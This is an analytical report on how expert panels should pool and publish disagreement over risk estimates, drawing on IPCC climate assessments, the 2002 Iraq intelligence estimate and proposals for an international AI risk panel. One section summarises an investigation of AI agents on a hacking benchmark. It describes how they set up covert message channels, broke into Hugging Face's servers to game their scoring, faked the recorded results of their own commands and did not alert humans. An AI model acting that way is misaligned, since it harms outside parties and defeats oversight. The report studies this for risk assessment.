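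The wording of a question can also obscure real differences between forecasters when the probabilities are tiny. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that in the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, but that it was probably smaller among the tournament's participants. Even a tenfold shift in their answers would exceed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters on extinction from AI.

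Organisers could weaken the incentive to follow current opinion by asking people to predict what a better-informed panel will believe several years from now. But they would have to choose the panel, and the search for cruxes suggests that the two groups would disagree about who should be on it. The sceptics would give most weight to superforecasters, and the concerned group to alignment researchers.

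## How should a report state a probability on which experts remain split?

Forecasters with opposing views on AI risk can argue for eight weeks and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Report writers facing such a split can pool the experts' probabilities into one number or show readers the disagreement. The pooled number depends heavily on the formula used, so pooling is less neutral than it looks.

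### Three ways to pool ten estimates

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least a million people by 2035. Six say 0.1% and four say 20%.

The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by the number of experts:

(6 × 0.1% + 4 × 20%) ÷ 10 = 80.6% ÷ 10 ≈ 8.1%

The median is the middle estimate. With ten experts, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth estimates in order of size. Both are 0.1%, so the median is 0.1%.

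The geometric mean of the odds takes more steps. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. An estimate of 0.1% becomes 0.001 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.001, and 20% becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The authors multiply the ten odds together, take the tenth root and turn the result back into a probability:

(0.001⁶ × 0.25⁴)^(1/10) ≈ 0.0091

0.0091 ÷ (1 + 0.0091) ≈ 0.9%

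| Method | Pooled probability | Narrowest IPCC term | Expected deaths if the event kills one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.1% | Very unlikely | 81,000 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.9% | Exceptionally unlikely | 9,000 |
| Median | 0.1% | Exceptionally unlikely | 1,000 |

The choice of formula alone changes the IPCC term, and it changes the expected deaths by a factor of about 80.

The median is also unstable when a panel splits into camps. If one of the six sceptics moved to 20%, the median would jump from 0.1% to about 10%. If a second did the same, it would reach 20%. These two moves would raise the mean only to 10% and then 12%.

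### The case for each method

The median protects a panel from wild or dishonest answers, because an expert who exaggerates from 20% to 90% does not change it. But for the same reason, the median would still be 0.1% if all four worried experts said 90%, which is a serious fault in a report meant to warn governments about disasters.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for using the mean. It gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea whom to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the answer is the mean, 5.5%. In the ten-person panel, the mean is correct if there is a 60% chance that the sceptics are right and a 40% chance that the others are.

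This argument is weak because it treats the size of a camp as the probability that the camp is right. If the organisers had invited eight sceptics and two worried experts, the mean would have been 4.1%, even with the same evidence. The mean is also barely affected by differences between small probabilities. If the six sceptics said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would fall only from 8.06% to 8.00%.

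The geometric mean of the odds would fall from 0.9% to about 0.014%. This sensitivity to low estimates is an advantage if the sceptics have strong evidence that the event is nearly impossible, and a disadvantage if they are just overconfident. If one expert says exactly zero, the pooled figure is zero, whatever the others say.

The geometric mean of the odds also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose a safety test gives a result that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming, so every expert doubles their odds. The geometric mean becomes 1.8% whether the panel pools before or after the experts update. With the mean, pooling first gives 14.9% and updating first gives 13.5%. Defenders of the mean reasonably reply that the worried camp expected the bad result more than the sceptics did and so deserves more weight afterwards. If the panel adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule, both calculations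 give 14.9%.

On ordinary questions, the geometric mean of the odds has a better record than the mean or the median. It beat both in the 2014 work by Satopää, Baron and colleagues on world events. On about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, its Brier score was 0.130, better than 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores by more than these differences, so the formula may matter less than who gets weight. Performance weights are based on the same idea. These results are little help in choosing between 0.1% and 8%, because questions about rare catastrophes hardly ever resolve.

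The best way to combine experts' probabilities depends on why they disagree. If they hold separate evidence and have considered one another's views, the geometric mean of the odds makes sense. If they reason from incompatible assumptions, the mean of the probabilities is better. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together sceptics and concerned forecasters. The two groups had heard the same arguments and still started from different comparisons, which looks more like a clash of assumptions. A panel split in that way should probably use the mean of the probabilities if it has to give one number, for example to work out how much a government should spend on prevention.

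### Four ways to report the split

| Format | What the report would print | What readers could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled number | 8.1% | No expert believes 8.1% |
| Range | 0.1% to 20% | Nobody is in the middle, and more experts are at the bottom |
| Whole distribution | Six at 0.1%, four at 20% | Why the camps disagree |
| Named positions with reasons | Who gives each figure, and why | Which camp is right |

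A panel whose ten members all said 8.1% would publish the same pooled number as the split panel. A government should respond differently to the two, because with the split panel it has much more to gain from research that shows which camp is wrong.

Pooling can also discard information that readers need for later calculations. Suppose the ten figures were annual risks, and a government wanted the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 30 years. Compounding the pooled 8.1% gives 0.919³⁰, or about 8%. But if the same camp is right every year, the chance is 0.6 × 0.999³⁰ + 0.4 × 0.8³⁰, or about 58%. Readers can do the second calculation only if the report prints the separate estimates.

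A range may hide disagreement even from careful readers. Juanchich and colleagues found that people inferred more scientific agreement from a numerical range than from the word "unlikely", so someone who reads "0.1% to 20%" may think the experts all share the same broad uncertainty.

Probabilities given without reasons can frustrate the people who have to act on them, as they did President Obama before the bin Laden raid. A report is more useful to these readers if it names each position and gives the reasons for it, because they can then ask which assumption divides the experts and whether anyone can test it.

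### Socolow's plea to the IPCC

Robert Socolow, a Princeton engineer who advises policymakers, asked for this kind of reporting after trying to use the IPCC's 2007 findings on climate sensitivity. The IPCC had called a range of 2.0°C to 4.5°C "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%. *High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements* (Socolow, 2011) describes how he split the remaining third evenly between values above and below the range. He planned to write that there was a 17% chance of a value above 4.5°C, about the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette. But the IPCC had written only that such values "cannot be excluded", which Socolow thought sounded like a lawyer's warning about a risk that nobody takes seriously.

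Martin Manning, who had helped lead the work, explained that some authors thought a value above 4.5°C was "very unlikely", while others thought the upper end was too uncertain for a firm probability. Socolow concluded that, in effect, some would have said 5% and others 17%. To help the authors decide, Manning had prepared a graph that labelled the region above the "likely" range with both "17%" and "Cannot be excluded". The published report kept only the vaguer label, which concealed the disagreement.

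Socolow then looked at eleven published estimates of the same probability. Five were between 3% and 9%, four were between 22% and 28%, one was 14% and one was 48%. The median, 14%, is the only estimate between the two clusters. Socolow acknowledged that some of the eleven were not independent, but thought that if the pattern held up, the IPCC should report that "two camps co-exist". Its authors could write that some of them believed 17% and others 5%, "and, in some detail, here's why". They could also describe research that might show which camp was wrong.

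The IPCC's likelihood terms overlap, which makes such a split easy to miss. All ten experts on the AI panel could sign a statement that the catastrophe is "unlikely", and the report would show them as unanimous even though their estimates differ by a factor of 200. Socolow wants authors who disagree like this to write that some of them would choose one term and some another, and to explain why.

If a report publishes the split, opponents of a policy can quote it as proof that scientists know nothing. Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in 2007 that governments no longer needed consensus as much as a full account of the uncertainty, partly because climate science had already established its general credibility. AI risk assessment has not established that credibility, so its authors have more reason to fear looking divided. However, the experts already disagree in public, and a report that hides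 this is unlikely to win over readers who know it. Socolow's main argument also applies to AI. Policymakers have to judge for themselves how urgent a danger is, and some will act on a small chance of disaster while others will give more weight to the most likely outcome.

### Separating probability from severity

The 0.1% and 20% estimates refer to a fixed threshold of one million deaths. A fixed threshold gives everyone the same event to forecast, and observers can later check whether it happened. But it treats 1.1 million deaths and the death of everyone alive as the same outcome, and it excludes 900,000 deaths.

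A panel can avoid this by asking for the probability of exceeding each of several levels of harm. Plotted on a graph, the answers form what risk analysts call an exceedance curve. These are invented answers for the two camps:

| Deaths from an AI-caused event by 2035 | Six sceptics | Four worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 5% | 40% |
| At least 100,000 | 1% | 30% |
| At least 1 million | 0.1% | 20% |
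| At least 100 million | 0.01% | 2% |
| At least 1 billion | 0.001% | 1% |

Probabilities should never increase down a column, because an event that kills a billion people also kills at least a thousand. The organisers can therefore easily spot mistakes by looking for increases. Subtracting each row from the one above gives the probability that the death toll falls between the two thresholds. For example, the worried experts put an 18% chance on between 1 million and 100 million deaths.

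The curve also shows where most of the expected harm is. If every event kills only the minimum number in its band, the worried experts expect about 11 million deaths on average, and nearly 90% of these come from the 1% chance of at least a billion deaths. The sceptics expect about 21,000. The worried experts' probability of at least a million deaths is 200 times the sceptics', but they expect more than 500 times as many deaths. A report that gave only the probability of a "catastrophe" would leave out the most important part of the dispute.

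The bottom of the table is also its least reliable part. Socolow cites the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that extreme outcomes may or may not dominate the total damage from climate change, depending on details of the probability distribution that nobody can currently know. A panel should therefore publish the reasoning behind its most extreme figures and describe the outcomes. Socolow, for example, imagines a museum display of two future worlds with the same greenhouse gas concentration, one lucky and one unlucky.

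Deaths and money need separate curves because there is no agreed exchange rate between them. Authoritarian lock-in fits on neither curve, so for harms like this the authors have to describe the outcome precisely and give its probability.

### The dissent in the 2002 estimate on Iraq

Named positions with reasons help only if they reach decision-makers. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons that contained a named dissent with reasons. Senators had asked for the estimate before voting on whether to authorise war, and officials completed it in less than three weeks.

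According to the declassified summary, *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), Iraq "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade" if nobody stopped it. A note in the same paragraph directs readers to an alternative view from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR). INR agreed that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making "at least a limited effort" to acquire related capabilities. But it thought the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" for a full programme, and it declined to predict when Iraq might have a weapon.

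Much of the dispute was about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. INR accepted the judgment of the Energy Department's technical experts that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. It cited the very large quantities, the way Iraq had tested the tubes and the lack of secrecy around the purchases. The Energy Department shared this view of the tubes but still believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

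INR was right about the tubes. A commission appointed by President Bush reports in *Case Study* that investigators concluded Iraq probably wanted them for rockets. The investigators also found no attempt to rebuild a nuclear weapons capability after 1991, so even INR had overstated Iraq's nuclear activity. The key judgments contain no dissent from the false claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so recording dissent could not correct this shared error.

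The dissent also gave no probability. The majority wrote that Iraq would "probably" have a bomb by 2010, and INR called the evidence "inadequate", so readers could not tell whether INR would have put the chance at 40% or 5%.

INR's objection to another claim appeared 60 pages after the claim itself. On page 24, the estimate describes Iraq as "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake", a refined form of uranium. INR considered the reports of Iraqi attempts to get uranium from Africa "highly dubious", but those words are on page 84, in an annex about the aluminium tubes. INR had written them for the main nuclear section, but staff accidentally moved them to the annex along with the discussion of the tubes, and INR's analysts did not notice. In *Niger Conclusions*, the Senate's intelligence committee partly blames the speed of the drafting and finds that the claim on page 24 overstated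 what the agencies knew.

The public had even less chance of learning about the disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a US think tank, compared the classified estimate with the unclassified version and found that the public text omitted the dissents by INR, the Energy Department and the Air Force. The public text also presented judgments as facts, for example by dropping "We judge" from "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" (biological weapons).

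Senators could read the full 92-page National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, but few seem to have done so. The Hill contacted senators who had taken part in the war vote for *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, and 22 said they had read it all beforehand. The Washington Post had earlier put the number at six, citing sign-in logs, but the intelligence committee told The Hill that no record existed. Twenty-two is probably too high, since senators had reason to exaggerate after the case for war had collapsed. Those who read the estimate drew different conclusions. Patrick Leahy said its findings were enough to justify voting against the war, while Pat Roberts said it was the reason for believing that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

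The dissent about the tubes did reach the president, so poor placement cannot explain everything. National Journal (2006) reported that a one-page summary delivered to Bush in early October 2002 mentioned that the Energy Department and INR thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. Later documents left the disagreement out again. In December, a CIA paper on Iraq's declaration to the United Nations mentioned the tubes and the uranium without INR's objections. The State Department then published a fact sheet that accused Iraq of hiding "efforts to procure uranium from Niger". INR, part of the same department, had asked to add "reported" before "efforts", but its request arrived too late.

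### Disclosing disagreement over AI tests

AI developers face a similar choice when their own staff disagree about whether a model is dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under one criterion, developers must at least state whether any notable uncertainty or disagreement arose in interpreting the results. For full credit, they must summarise it and explain how they dealt with it, for example by asking independent experts or telling senior leaders before releasing the model.

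Under the standard, a developer whose staff all agreed has to say so. This partly addresses Socolow's complaint that expert groups tend to stay silent about severe outcomes they do not understand well, because a developer loses points for staying silent.

The standard includes an invented example in which three of the eight core members of a safety team disagree with a "medium risk" rating. One finds some observations from a trial more worrying than its numerical results, another wants four to six more weeks of adversarial testing, and the third expects the model to improve faster than the company predicts. Three outside experts review the dispute and vote two to one for the rating, but call the minority's concerns technically sound. The company's leaders keep the rating but schedule the next evaluation sooner and add monitoring.

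This example is much more informative than "some experts disagree", since readers learn how many people objected, why, and what the company did about it. A bare count of three out of eight would have suggested that the objectors shared a single minority position, but each objection called for a different response. The example gives no probabilities, though, so readers cannot tell how far apart the two sides are.

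McCaslin and colleagues designed the standard to measure how clearly developers report their tests, not whether their conclusions are right. The developer also decides which disagreements are "notable" and may leave out sensitive details. An outsider therefore cannot check a report that no disagreement arose.

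## What review procedure would suit an international AI risk report?

To publish its experts' disagreements with reasons that readers can trust, a report needs someone to record the disagreements and try to refute the reasons. Evidence from intelligence analysis, climate assessment and forecasting supports a seven-step procedure for this. Nobody has tried all seven steps together, so the case for combining them is an inference, though some individual steps have better support.

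### The steps and the evidence for them

1. The authors define the event, the severity threshold and the date. The evidence is historical: the 2026 Delphi study first set a threshold too low, and some of the ice-sheet experts misread the questions.
2. The authors and a group of outside experts each write down a private probability before any discussion. The evidence is partly experimental, since the groups in the Great Barrier Reef test began this way and did well, but no group began differently. The better reason is practical: without a figure from before the review, nobody can calculate whether the review improved it.
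3. The organisers appoint two panels with the same evidence and the same deadline. One argues that the draft overstates the risk, and the other argues that it understates it. The evidence for covering both directions is historical, since Team B looked for error in only one. Experiments favour sincere critics over assigned ones, but did not measure probabilities.
4. The authors answer each main objection in writing, and either change the figure or explain why they have not. The evidence is historical. Reviewers objected to the IPCC's passage on Himalayan glaciers, and Israel's devil's advocate unit wrote to senior leaders in September 2023, but nobody had to give either of them a proper answer.
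5. Everyone who gave a private estimate gives another one. A recorder from outside both panels, who did not help write the draft, notes what changed and which argument changed it. This step is only inferred, from the lack of any such record for Team B or the bin Laden red team.
6. The report prints the remaining split beside the claim, with numbers and reasons. The evidence is historical: readers could easily miss the misplaced dissent on uranium in the 2002 estimate on Iraq. That governments would decide better after seeing a split is an inference.
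7. Someone scores the claims after their deadlines. The evidence is historical and fairly strong, since scoring revealed specific, correctable errors in Canadian and CIA forecasts.

The organisers can also use the private estimates to find sincere critics without letting a sponsor pick them. If the draft gives a risk of 5%, the organisers could draw one panel by lot from the experts who said less than 2% and the other from those who said more than 10%. Experts who know this rule might exaggerate to get a seat, so the method would work best the first time it is used.

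Either panel should be free to report that it found no good argument, so that its objections carry some information.

### Turning a sentence into a testable claim

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) states that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", referring to loss of control of AI. Reviewers would have difficulty with the first step of reviewing this sentence.

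The report has two definitions of loss of control. The summary requires "no clear path to regaining control", while the chapter on the subject requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". If engineers saw no way to regain control for a week and then found a cheap fix, the incident might meet the first definition but not the second.

The chapter also lists seven relevant capabilities, including deception, evading oversight and self-replication, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree on which combination or level would be enough. The word "current" is also a problem, because the evidence stops before December 2025. The chapter reports that the time AI agents can work alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, that time doubled again by July 2026.

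As worded, the sentence also leaves one panel with almost nothing to do, since nobody can argue that "lack the capabilities" overstates what current systems can do. A probability would give both panels room. The authors might replace the sentence with a forecast such as this one:

*By 31 December 2027, AI agents will have kept operating on computers without authorisation for at least 30 days after the people responsible first tried to stop them.*

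The experts would give separate probabilities for this event, for a case that also causes at least $1 billion in losses, and for a case that kills at least a million people. The lowest level could be met in a trivial way, for example on a forgotten server, but it is also the level most likely to give the scorers something to check in 2028.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gave both panels something to argue about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

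OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The test's designers estimate that about 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. Some discovered they could leave messages there by creating folders with long names.

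Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the test was scored. On 11 July, they gained the ability to run their own commands on the company's servers, and then reached private databases. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against hacking turned off.

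### What each panel could argue

The panel arguing that the draft understates the risk could start by challenging the chapter's heading "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible". The agents in July worked for days without human direction. One that was running out of budget passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. The agents divided up work, built tools for one another and adopted digital signatures after one accidentally impersonated another.

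After OpenAI found agents misusing the software store, it replaced the store with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the agents' messages. Experiments restarted the next day, and by the evening of 8 July new agents had set up message boards again.

This panel could also point out how little the agents did to warn anyone. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack, often after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. At least 96 agents faked the recorded results of their own commands, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. These findings are worrying for developers who hope to use some AI systems to supervise others, one of the safeguards the 2026 report describes.

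The panel arguing that the draft overstates the risk would defend a low figure for the new forecast. It could answer that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to escape. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring system or access to it, and avoiding shutdown was not among the seven categories of motive. The faked results were small tests, and the agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

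The agents also badly misunderstood their situation. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they did not submit these flags because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed immediately and avoided days of elaborate work.

The attack was also fragile. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once, probably because something outside shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. One agent mistook the resulting error message for a sign that the service was busy and decided to wait. OpenAI later deactivated the research model.

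Both panels could use the investigation's weaknesses to support their arguments. METR had to rely on AI to read most of the records, and warns that this may have made the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was, or their coordination more impressive.

### Why the incident does not settle the claim

The original sentence described the systems of 2025, which may have lacked dangerous capabilities even if the research model of July 2026 had them. The incident is therefore better evidence that the sentence needed an expiry date than that it was wrong when it was written.

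People also regained control of the attack on Hugging Face within days, so it was not a loss of control by either definition. But this does not show that the agents lacked the capabilities to cause one. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires an AI that has the capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully and an environment that gives it the opportunity. If agents are not trying to avoid shutdown, their behavior reveals little about how well they could avoid it.

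The investigation also left out some of the most relevant evidence. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, which did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its own systems after that date.

The panels would therefore have to argue about how much the incident should change the estimate. Suppose the authors' median for the lowest level of the new forecast was 3% before considering the incident. One panel argues that such an incident is three times as likely if the forecast event is coming as it is otherwise, which by Bayes' rule would raise the estimate to about 8.5%. The other panel argues that careless testing would produce such incidents whether or not the event is coming, and puts the ratio at 1.2, which gives about 3.6%. The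 authors would have to choose a ratio and defend it. The recorder would then note whether the experts' private estimates moved and which argument they credited.

The panels could also agree on a test that would narrow their disagreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a recommendation by a researcher named Righetti to start from a result that would persuade policymakers and work backwards to a practical test. Righetti's example is a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts to make biological weapons. For loss of control, researchers could put agents in a sealed copy of a company's network, give them a task that shutdown would interrupt, and measure how long they keep running while engineers try to stop them. Each panel would state in advance which result would change its estimate.

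Such a test would be more informative if the model failed it. Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues contrast this with the view of Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". With two panels, neither side bears the whole burden of proof, because each has to argue for a figure.

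### Objections

Opponents of regulation could use the dissent to manufacture doubt. The US government used the 2025 climate working group's draft this way before critics had replied. An AI panel could reduce the danger by publishing each objection only alongside the authors' answer and the experts' final estimates. It could also require objectors to propose a probability and give evidence for it, which would discourage questions meant only to cause delay. Politicians could still quote the exchange selectively, but they can also exploit vague wording by citing "experts disagree" as a reason to wait.

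**Two panels could create false balance.** If 19 of 20 experts put a risk below 1%, a report that gave the twentieth equal space would mislead its readers. The two panels should have equal time and evidence, but no guaranteed share of the published text and no extra weight in the final estimates. The report would publish all 20 estimates. The organisers could also use the procedure only for claims where the private estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, so that nobody has to argue against something almost every expert accepts.

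**States and companies could capture the selection of experts.** Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies. People from the industry have also helped to shape proposals for such bodies. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) had seven signatories, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google.

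Excluding everyone with industry experience would deprive a panel of much of its technical knowledge. The organisers could instead bar people from reviewing claims about their own employer. Drawing critics by lot would make it harder to pack the panels, but whoever chooses the pool would still have great influence. If a government filled the pool with its allies, even a fair draw would select only allies. The organisers should therefore take nominations from many sources and publish who nominated each expert.

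**Developers hold the evidence.** Two panels with equal access would still mostly be guessing if they could see very little of it. The July investigation shows the benefits and limits of voluntary access. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 agent records with unedited reasoning, and more data on request. But OpenAI also set the dates, could remove non-public information from the published report, and did not let the investigators run the research model. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis. They acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again.

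A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The commenter suggested making this compulsory for serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

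Governments could also collect the evidence. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes an arrangement in which countries gather and analyse most of the data, while the UN combines their reports and asks follow-up questions. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks this way. For AI, the arrangement would depend heavily on the United States, which opposed the UN panel.

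Until access improves, the report should list what each panel asked for but did not get. If a panel claims that a missing result favours its side, it should have to explain why, so that neither panel can repeat Team B's mistake of treating an absence of evidence as support.

**Annual reports leave little time.** The UN panel had only weeks to write its preliminary report, and Oweke notes that its members are spread around the world and meet mainly online. It could put the ten or so most important claims through the seven steps, but not every sentence. In the 2023 debate between forecasters, the median sceptic spent 80 hours over eight weeks. At that rate, two panels of four people would need 640 hours, or about 16 weeks of full-time work for one person. This is feasible for a report with more than 100 contributors, though the authors would need more time to reply.

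Rushing a review can also weaken its findings. METR's team of three first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and received the full set of messages only at the end of that visit. The team could not reach confident conclusions in its first draft. It went back twice, and its findings changed substantially each time. An annual report should therefore let the recorder reopen a claim when important evidence arrives after publication.

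### What other proposals offer

Most published proposals focus on who should assess AI and how independent the assessors should be. They contain less guidance on what assessors should do when they disagree.

The most detailed plan for handling disagreement is in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who was in the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, argues that existing bodies summarise evidence but none builds scientific consensus. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, to set up a year-round working group, hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the conference.

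The surveys and debates resemble the second, third and fifth steps of the procedure above. However, a survey of everyone at a conference could not show whether a debate changed people's minds, because they would also have heard other talks. The organisers would need to compare people who attended the debate with similar people who did not. The surveys would also measure only agreement, unless they included questions whose answers can be checked later for accuracy.

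Bommasani responds to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before they reached a consensus. People who disagree about the risks can still agree on better ways to measure them, or on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty. This is persuasive for the paper's two examples, choosing good tests of AI models and deciding which models a law should cover, but less so for extreme risks. Bommasani concedes that a search for consensus may play these down, and that AI experts disagree about them most. A conference that published only what its members agreed on would therefore say least about the most serious risks.

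Oweke is more concerned with whether governments and scientists will trust the UN panel. Oweke calls for transparent decisions, diverse perspectives and rigorous methods for selecting evidence and reviewing drafts, but does not propose a way to record or resolve disagreements.

But Oweke also sees an opportunity in the panel's lack of detailed rules. Governments could not agree on them, so the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write them. The IPCC can change its procedures only if its member governments agree. The UN panel's leaders could adopt private estimates, opposed panels and written replies themselves, before the first comprehensive report in 2027. They could also try the procedure earlier on one of the panel's short thematic briefs, which Oweke notes will receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.
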